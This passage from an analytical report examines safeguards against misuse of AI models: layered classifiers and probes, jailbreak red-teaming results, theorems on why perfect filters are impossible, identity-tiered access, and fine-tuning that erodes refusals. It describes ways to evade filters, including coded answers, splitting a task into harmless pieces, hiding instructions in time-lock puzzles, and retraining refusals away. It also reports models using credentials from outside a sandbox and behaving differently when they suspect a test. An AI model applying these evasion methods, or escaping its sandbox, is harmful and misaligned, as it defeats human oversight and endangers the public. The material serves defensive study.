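The last layer is review after the fact. Larkfield's software and staff can search its records for suspicious patterns across many conversations and suspend an account. They have far more context than a filter has for a single exchange, but by then the user already has the answer. Larkfield may also know only that the request came from the tax firm's account, and need the firm's help to find out who typed it.

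### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Developers have to run these checks on all their traffic, so cost limits how good the checks can be. Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added about 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed for filtering by reusing activations, the intermediate values that the main model already computes as it generates text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. For an example model with 27 billion weights, the team estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, or word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

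In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so engineers can set the probe to be very sensitive. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the more thorough classifier.

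Multiplying the layers' failure rates together underestimates how many harmful requests get past all of them. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten and their mistakes were independent, one in 1,000 would get past all three. If they all missed the same requests, one in ten would. Real layers fall somewhere between, because language models trained on similar data often misclassify the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on attacks that their testers had written. Two separate classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than a classifier and a probe did. Combining a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it took less compute.

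### What testers have measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden questions in a given area, because whoever finds one can reuse it.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. The testers knew how the system was built and tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) and concluded that the classifiers had defended the model well.

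That conclusion looked less secure after Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack a system of the same design, using eight target questions. The testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions and the team graded each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers had spent an average of 27 hours finding them.

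The same team went on to test three newer designs:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

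The last system, which Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the best published result for a complete set of filters on a hosted model. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover and did not work on every one of the eight questions.

The evidence that this system is safer than the oldest one is weaker than the table suggests. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and testers would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The evidence that it uses less compute is much stronger.

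The testers in a reward programme may also not be the best attackers. None found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the system with two exchange classifiers. Expert testers outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models, often in partnership with their developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

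The institute also found that good safeguards had become much harder to defeat. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

These figures come from the best-defended subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, compared attacks on a single model and put the effort at about five hours for a narrow category of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some of this difference is deliberate. Anthropic trained the classifiers in these tests on rules about weapons of mass destruction, and such classifiers are not meant to catch fraud. Developers also find it easier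 to block a subject that has few harmless uses. Still, SB 1047's list of critical harms included cyberattacks as well as biological weapons, and a strong result on one is little evidence of a strong result on the other.

Trained refusals alone let through many more harmful requests than the full set of filters does. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate of 8.5 percent is about a fifth of Sol's, but an attacker who faced only this layer would still succeed about once in 12 requests of the kind that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also uses classifiers and later review, so these percentages do not measure the failure rate of the whole system.

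Developers can't count on models resisting attack better as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences in how well models resisted attack. Resistance depended on how much work the company had put into its defences. Attackers' tools are also improving. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

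### Repeated attempts

The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the best result in the table, taken at face value, gives a p of one in 198,000. A person who made 1,000 attempts would then have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding a high-risk jailbreak. Reaching a 50 percent chance would take about 137,000 attempts, or about 1,200 hours at the testers' average pace. That is a serious obstacle for one person, but if 1,000 people made 1,000 attempts each, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is over 99 percent.

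The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can make it too pessimistic or too optimistic. VentureBeat reported results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. In coding tasks, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63.0 percent with 100. If attempts were independent, the same starting rate would give about 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with 100.

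The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success because some targets are harder than others. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success on half of the targets and no chance on the other half, the average success rate for a single attempt is 10 percent. At that rate, the formula gives a near-certain chance of success after 100 attempts, but the attacker can never succeed on more than half of the targets. In general, a mixture of easy and hard targets with the same average p gives a lower chance of success than the formula does.

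Once somebody finds a jailbreak and it spreads, the success rate understates the risk until the developer notices and repairs the filter. One discovery in 198,000 attempts could therefore lead to thousands of harmful answers or to none, depending on who made it and how quickly the developer reacts. This is a good reason for later review, even though the review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer.

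### Harmless requests

Larkfield could stop more attacks by lowering its classifiers' thresholds, but it would also block more harmless requests. Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds for several of their test systems so that the systems would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

If a large service handled a billion requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would block a million harmless requests daily. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newest filtering system on real traffic alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting on 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 percent of requests. At a billion requests a day, that would be 500,000, including any that the system was right to flag. The company's first published system refused 0.38 percent, which would be 3.8 million a day.

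Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous, which makes 1,000 a day, and that the filter catches 99 percent of them. It misses 10 a day and blocks 990. At a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, it also blocks a million harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in 1,000 is dangerous. Larkfield would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers to read every blocked request at a minute each. A company can't sensibly treat a flag as proof of bad intent, or suspend every account that triggers one.

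The burden also falls unevenly. A chemist or virologist may often trigger a filter for weapons, while someone asking for a recipe or a tax form hardly ever will. Cunningham and colleagues noted that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The rate in a university laboratory can be much higher than the average of 0.05 percent across all users.

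### Whether a perfect filter could exist

Engineers will probably keep improving these figures. Whether they could ever build a filter that makes no mistakes of either kind is partly a mathematical question. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) answer it for an idealised language model in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, using twentieth-century results about the limits of computation.

An output can be treated as a string (any finite sequence of characters) and a policy as a set of forbidden strings. A "guard" is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict of block or pass. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A guard can easily meet either demand alone, by blocking everything or passing everything, but meeting both is difficult.

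The theorem needs two more definitions. A model is *full* if it can produce every finite string, each in response to some prompt and some sequence of random choices. A policy is *decidable* if a single program can determine, for any string and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search the string for them.

By the theorem, an exact guard exists for a full model if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is immediate, because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard.

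Conversely, suppose that someone has built an exact guard. A program can then decide whether the policy forbids any given string. It tries the possible prompts and random choices in a fixed order until one of them makes the model produce the string. This search must end because the model is full. The program then gives the prompt and the string to the guard, whose correct verdict determines whether the policy forbids the string. So if no program can decide the policy, no exact guard can exist.

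A guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, programmers could add a list of corrections and obtain an exact guard, which cannot exist for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Undecidable policies are easy to find when a model writes software. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A policy that forbids programs from deleting the user's files is undecidable for the same reason. For any program, someone could write a new one that runs the original in isolation and deletes the files if the original stops. A guard that could always tell whether a program deletes files could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Henry Rice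 extended this kind of argument in 1953, and Amer and colleagues adapt his theorem to show that every policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform is undecidable, except the two that forbid every program or none.

The theorem's implications for the question about nerve agents are less clear. Amer and colleagues prove that a policy against harmful instructions is undecidable for an idealised reader who carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No real chemist can do this, and they state that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". Whether a ban on useful weapons instructions is decidable depends on how the ban is worded, and nobody has specified exactly which strings count as "useful to a poisoner".

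### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at some maximum length, so they are not full and have a finite number of possible outputs. In principle, an exact guard could be a table with the correct verdict for each output. With 100,000 different tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, that table would need 10^5000 entries, far too many to store. A shorter method might exist for a particular policy, and Amer and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They show that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the correct guard for every length limit it is given.

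The theorem also doesn't show that filters don't work, because it sets no lower limit on their *average* error. A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong very rarely, if the mistakes concern strings that hardly ever occur. Suppose a finite set of strings covers 99.9 percent of the answers a model gives in practice. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else never lets through a forbidden answer, and it blocks a permitted one at most 0.1 percent of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, decidable or not, although no general method can produce it for an undecidable one.

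But a low average error is weak protection against people who look for the errors. Amer and colleagues express this with a bound. Suppose a fraction α of requests comes from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the guard with probability σ, and each such answer causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least α × σ × λ, however accurate the guard is on ordinary traffic. This bound doesn't depend on undecidability. With invented figures of one attacker in 100 million requests, a 1 percent chance of success and a $500 million loss, it comes to five cents a request, or $50 million a day for a service with a billion daily requests. Most successful jailbreaks cause no such loss, so the real figures must be far lower, but the formula shows why a developer might accept many false alarms in a few catastrophic subjects and hardly any elsewhere.

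### Watching actions

A filter evaluates a program from its text, while a monitor observes the program as it runs and can stop it before its next action. The policy about deleted files, which no guard can enforce exactly, is simple for a monitor to enforce. The monitor lets the program run and blocks any command to delete a file, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. A program can always do this when the policy is a list of forbidden actions. For instance, Larkfield could let its model write and run code for the hospital while a monitor blocks every attempt to send patient records outside the hospital's network. The guarantee holds only if someone lists the harmful actions in advance and the monitor observes every action and can stop it.

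Those conditions can be hard to meet. A cyberattack may consist of actions that are each ordinary on their own, such as opening a connection and writing a file, with the harm in what the program writes. When the harm lies in giving someone information, the monitor has to determine whether a text is forbidden, which is the same problem as filtering. Monitoring is therefore more useful for a model that operates software than for one that answers questions about nerve agents.

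### Coded answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already used Rice's theorem to argue that no filter can reliably recognise harmful programs. They conceded that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they added an argument that works even for answers of limited length.

Glukhov and colleagues start from the reasonable principle that if a text is forbidden, a coded version should be forbidden too, provided the recipient can decode it. They also assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes. If a policy permits some strings and forbids others, a reversible code can turn any forbidden string into any permitted one, for example by swapping the two and leaving all other strings unchanged. When a permitted string appears as an answer, the filter therefore can't rule out that it encodes a forbidden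 one and that the user can decode it. Under the principle, the filter must then forbid the permitted string too, so the only consistent policies are to permit every answer or to permit none.

Amer and colleagues found that exact guards do exist for answers of limited length. This seems to contradict the result of Glukhov and colleagues because the two papers define a policy differently. Amer and colleagues fix the set of forbidden strings in advance, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues, whether a string is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode, which the filter doesn't know.

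The proof relies on some codes that no attacker would have. To turn "good morning" back into ten pages of laboratory instructions, a user would need a key that already contained the instructions, so they would not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and note that in practice an attacker would need a code they could use without knowing the answer beforehand. Such general codes exist. A model that can run programs can apply them accurately, but one without such tools often makes mistakes.

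Cunningham and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy falls when an attacker makes it disguise its answers to get past a filter. They tried two known attacks of this kind on difficult, harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent correctly, but its score fell to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore be using a much less capable model. The team found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggested that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

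The theorem also assumes that the filter checks only the answer. If the filter checks the request as well, it may find the instructions for the code there, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply in that case. This is a theoretical reason to prefer exchange classifiers, which Anthropic arrived at by studying actual attacks. But working out what complicated instructions would make a model do can be as hard as predicting what a program will do, so checking the request doesn't settle every case.

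### Harmful tasks in permitted pieces

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a person can get around a filter without using codes, by dividing a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own, asking for each part in a separate conversation, and putting the answers together. Even a perfect policy would permit each answer, because other people have good reasons to ask for it. A filter that judges one exchange at a time can't stop this, however accurate it is.

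Glukhov and colleagues show that even if a model can answer only yes or no, a user can extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, as long as the input filter allows the questions. Restricting the form of answers therefore won't prevent this unless it makes the model nearly useless.

The attacker must know how to divide the task and reassemble it, which is often a large part of the expertise they lack. A model that supplies only letters of the alphabet, for example, doesn't help anyone write a weapons manual. But the model might also supply the plan for dividing and reassembling the task, and Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the danger has to be judged case by case. Their argument is strongest for software, where programmers routinely build large programs from ordinary parts.

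Developers can respond by reviewing requests later and connecting those that a single account made over weeks. OpenAI reported that it had made Astra's safeguards better at using context across conversations. But a person who uses several accounts, or several companies' models, leaves no single record that shows the whole task.

### Puzzles that a filter has no time to solve

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study this problem with tools from cryptography. They consider filters outside the model, which can test it with prompts but can't inspect its weights.

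Their main theorem is about prompts and uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. In one version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a large number N. The solver must start from a given number and square it repeatedly, say a billion times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N at each step. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do these steps one after another. The maker can use the primes to take a shortcut to the result.

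Ball and colleagues imagine a model that can solve time-lock puzzles and an attacker who hides a harmful instruction inside one. The attacker encodes the puzzle in the arbitrary word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that must run much faster than the model doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. They prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and an attacker for which every such filter fails.

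A companion theorem covers filters on answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. The harm must be hard to recognise, as in a long business plan with a damaging consequence that nobody can easily foresee. The theorem doesn't apply if people can readily tell that an answer is harmful, as they can with many weapons instructions, and Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter would then be easy to build.

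These theorems show that some models defeat outside filters, but not that any model on the market does, and Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways. They add that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network, which exploited a flaw that experts had considered theoretical. The example is a reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack on a language model is. The prompt theorem would matter in practice only if someone built or trained a model to open hidden puzzles, or if a model learned to do so without its developer noticing.

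The prompt theorem also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. A developer could avoid this limitation by using as much computing for the filter as for the model, which would roughly double the total computing required. Ball and colleagues object that if the filter is as powerful as the model, someone has to ensure that the filter can be trusted too.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with outside filters alone, and that safeguards have to use the model's internal workings. They don't prove that inside filters would succeed, but their theorems don't rule out the kind of probe that Anthropic uses, which works on the activations of the model it protects. Larkfield can build such a probe because it has the model's weights. The tax firm sends text to Larkfield and gets text back, so any filter it adds to its own software is an outside filter.

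## Uses the developer cannot foresee

A filter, even one built into the model, can use only what passes between the user and the model. Whether an answer leads to harm can depend on facts that never appear in that exchange, such as who asked and what that person does next.

### The same answer for an owner and an intruder

Suppose the tax firm has made part of its source code public. One of the firm's programmers pastes 300 lines into Larkfield's model and asks whether they contain a security flaw. The model replies that the login page accepts a password-reset code without checking whose account it belongs to. The programmer adds the missing check that afternoon.

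If an intruder had asked first, pasting in the same 300 lines and asking the same question, he would have received the same answer and used it to reset a customer's password and copy her tax returns. The two conversations are identical, so a filter that blocks one must block the other. Larkfield's model could ask why the user wants to know, but the intruder would say that he works for the firm.

Wybitul (2025) calls this problem the dual-use dilemma in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. An ability is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm. Wherever a developer draws the line, the model will refuse some legitimate requests and answer some harmful ones. Trained refusals and filters consider context, but they infer it from the request, and an attacker can invent that context.

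Software companies use language models to find flaws in their own code. Mozilla, for example, has spent much of 2026 searching its Firefox browser with successive Claude models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a Mozilla engineer as saying that the newest model roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Firefox's code is public, so an intruder with the same model could run the same search.

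### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. A week earlier it had expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to 150, in more than 15 countries, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026).

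Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier was triggered, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the cybersecurity restrictions but removed those on biology and chemistry, so that users trusted in one subject would not get unrestricted access in the other.

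Switching to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would, since a harmless user loses only the difference in capability between the two models. But an attacker whose request triggers the classifier can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 provides.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company treated requests like the programmer's. It classed finding vulnerabilities as "ambiguous" and building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws) as harmful. Fable 5's classifiers blocked both, along with a wide "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. The owner and the intruder would both have had to use Opus 4.8 instead, while a Glasswing member could have used Mythos 5.

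By 12 June the U.S. government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite the block. In one case, the model wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. If that is right, an attacker gained very little from this bypass. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which stopped the technique more than 99 percent of the time but flagged more harmless programming requests.

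In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that anyone could now use the public model to find vulnerabilities, though the model would still redirect requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are trial attacks on a system. This change, along with more precise classifiers, cut cybersecurity interventions in the company's programming tool by about 60 percent per session. As in June, a request to find vulnerabilities could come from a system's owner or from an intruder, but Anthropic was now willing to have the model answer both.

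### Three kinds of ignorance

The California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would make developers liable for failing to foresee and block "any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm. Developers can fail to foresee or block a harmful use in several ways, which need different remedies.

A developer may not have imagined how a model could be used. Anthropic never trained its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. When it tested them on this task, the Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated models built for protein work. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

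A developer can block uses it hasn't thought of by blocking a whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. This would probably have stopped a dangerous task that nobody at the company had foreseen, though it also stopped harmless homework questions. Critics are therefore wrong to assume that safeguards stop only the uses their designers had in mind, except in subjects that nobody thought to block. In August the company narrowed the classifier, which reduced the number of blocked queries by about 85 percent. Patients could then get help with their lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

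In other cases the developer has imagined the use but can't tell what it is for. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. To tell these scientists from poisoners, Larkfield would need to know something about the people asking, and imagining more uses would not give it that information.

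The developer may also not know what a deployer has added to the model, and such additions can matter a great deal. When Anthropic connected Mythos 5.1 to freely available software for designing and folding proteins, nearly half of the model's designs bound to their targets, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the ability of such systems lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model. If one of Larkfield's customers builds a system like this, Larkfield may know who the customer is but not what the system can do.

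### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor use their example of phishing emails to argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

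They also apply the argument to biological weapons. In 2024 they wrote that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping.

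Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful no matter who asks for them. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but removed these after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown consented. They added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudes, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. This concedes that a developer that lacks context can still refuse everyone, and that for some kinds of content little is lost by doing so.

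In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures do belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The objection is most persuasive for abilities that are dangerous in nearly every context. Very few people have a good reason to make a pathogen spread more easily, and a single misuse could kill a great many people. Larkfield can therefore conclude that its public model should refuse such requests without knowing who is asking.

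Events since 2024 have strengthened this objection. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. If the company's own assessment is correct, the point about information on the internet no longer covers everything a model can offer. The point about context still holds. Even exploit writing, which Anthropic classes as harmful, is ordinary work for security testers. A developer can justify refusing strangers from the ability and its potential damage alone, but it needs information from outside the conversation to make an exception for a particular tester.

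### What testing before release can show

If a tester gets Larkfield's model to write a working exploit, the model has that ability. If the tester fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have worded the request badly, stopped too early or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. No number of failed attempts can therefore prove that the model lacks the ability.

Testers also can't assume that a tool will help a new model only as much as it helped the last one. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5 improved three times as much as Opus 4.8. Customers can also get more out of a model after release by spending more on computing. Ansari describes two ways they do this, sampling many answers and letting the model reason for longer. A developer that tests 50 attempts at a task therefore has not measured what a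 customer can achieve with 5,000.

Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The bypass that Amazon reported was narrow, so it didn't contradict the outside testers' result, but a search for universal jailbreaks could easily miss a failure of that kind. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

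A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In November, Anthropic reported on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, so the improvement may be smaller than the drop from 39 to 3.1 percent.

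Narayanan and Kapoor think testers should assume that people can misuse the model, and find out what attackers will soon be able to do with it so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work. A developer has a reason not to look very hard, because if it found a dangerous ability it couldn't block, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

### What SB 1047 asked developers to foresee

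Under the enrolled bill, a developer had to assess before release whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Larkfield could start from the few catastrophes in the definition of critical harm and work backwards to the abilities each would require. That is still difficult, but much less work than the task CalChamber described.

The bill's exclusion for publicly available information further narrowed what a developer had to anticipate. If a poisoner learned from Larkfield's model only what he could have found in a library textbook, the deaths would not count as a critical harm under the bill, and Larkfield would not have needed to anticipate his question.

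This exclusion covered only information that a model gave out, so it would not have applied if a model carried out an attack itself, even by a well-known method. Facts that only a specialist could gather from dozens of journal articles might not have qualified either. The California bill also required a source "other than a covered model". A developer in Anthropic's position after the Amazon report could therefore have pointed to a small model that gave the same answer, but not to a rival's model large enough for the bill to cover.

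The exclusion for immaterial contributions further narrowed what a developer had to foresee. If criminals built an attack program that could disable a power grid and used Larkfield's model only to translate the program's menus, Larkfield would not have had to foresee that use. The exclusion would not have applied if the model had found the grid's weaknesses and written the exploits, even if Larkfield had never heard of the program.

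Neither exclusion helps when a user hides their purpose. An exploit for a water company's control system may be unavailable elsewhere and essential to an attack, but the company's own testers may also need it. Under the bill, Larkfield's position would then have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, which could include finding out who its customers were.

### Identity checks and tiered access

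Wybitul proposes that developers get context from a source that is harder to fake than the request. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, such as advanced virology, and the system would check whether the user had the credentials for it. Everyday answers would need no credentials, and nobody would get clearly harmful ones. A researcher at a recognised institute could then get an answer about the surface proteins of a virus, while an anonymous user could not. This would also hinder a user without credentials who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, because the answers would fall into the same restricted category.

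Anthropic adopted a system much like this for cybersecurity in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the system's three tiers and a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten simulated cyber operations five times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) also reports the test's result without any safeguards, which corresponds to the top tier.

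| Access | Who can get it | What it allows | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own source code | 0% |
| Defense | Security teams, some individual researchers | Also analysing malware and confirming flaws | 8% |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised trial attacks | 68% |
| Specialized | A few organisations, reviewed with the U.S. government | Also tests on power grids, flight systems and the like | 67.6% |

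The restrictions worked as intended for the requests in the test. But the test did not measure how well Anthropic chooses whom to admit, and a dishonest employee of an approved testing firm would have the same access as an honest one.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* lists the entry requirements. Applicants for the Defense tier need an identity check and a paid subscription. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic verifies the company and requires phishing-resistant login. Reviews for that tier may take weeks, and freelance security testers can't join, however good their record.

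Biologists have waited longer for more capable models. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered academics subsidised accounts but kept biology and chemistry researchers on its less capable Opus models. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of U.S. organisations could use it, so a vaccine laboratory in another country would have had to wait.

A check may also verify a fact other than the one the developer needs. Perez recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone in June because it could not sort its users by nationality. Even a thorough check of someone's profession doesn't reveal their purpose. A government weapons laboratory could easily supply qualified staff with institutional email addresses. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its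 models "could support biological weapons development".

### Account history and the deployer's part

Larkfield can learn more about a customer's purpose from their activity over time. The programmer's account might show months of work on the tax software, while the intruder's might be a day old and already contain questions about ten other companies' code. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of review much easier than judging one request at a time, partly because an analyst can also use a later attack as evidence of the user's intent.

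This works only if someone stores the conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through cloud partners. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log all employee access to it. Many companies in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept, because they handle material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports.

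Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer keeps the records in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse or stolen passwords, and any warning goes to the customer's own staff. No Anthropic employee needs to read the data. This suits a bank that is worried about a rogue employee, but it is much less useful if the people running the company are misusing the model, because they would receive the warnings about themselves. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing deployed models and likewise found that the available methods work only if the deployer cooperates. None was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

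A cooperative deployer can often supply context that Larkfield lacks. The tax firm knows its customers' names and that none of them needs its software to answer questions about virology. It can restrict the model to tax and decide which tools to connect. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Under SB 1047, Larkfield could have written such duties into its contracts, but the bill would have voided any clause that made customers take on the developer's liability in return for access. Larkfield would have had to choose its deployers carefully, and some small firms might have lost access because checking them cost more than their business was worth.

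## Changes made by third parties

A deployer that keeps to its contract may still want to change the model. The hospital might fine-tune Larkfield's model to write discharge letters in the house style. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, intentionally or not. How well Larkfield can prevent this depends mostly on whose computers do the training.

### Why a model can unlearn a refusal

Suppose refusal training has cut the chance that Larkfield's model answers a question about nerve agents from 90 percent to 1 percent. The training changes how the model tends to respond but leaves most of the chemistry information in the model intact.

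Anyone who can train the model on dangerous requests paired with helpful answers can make it more likely to answer such requests again. They need few examples because they don't have to teach the model any chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities and rarely alters them. A little more fine-tuning can therefore restore an ability that seemed lost.

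A customer can also weaken refusals by accident. The hospital's training examples would all be reasonable questions followed by direct answers, so training would reward the model only for answering and never for refusing. The weights that produce refusals also affect the rest of the model's behaviour, so training can shift them even when the data has nothing to do with weapons.

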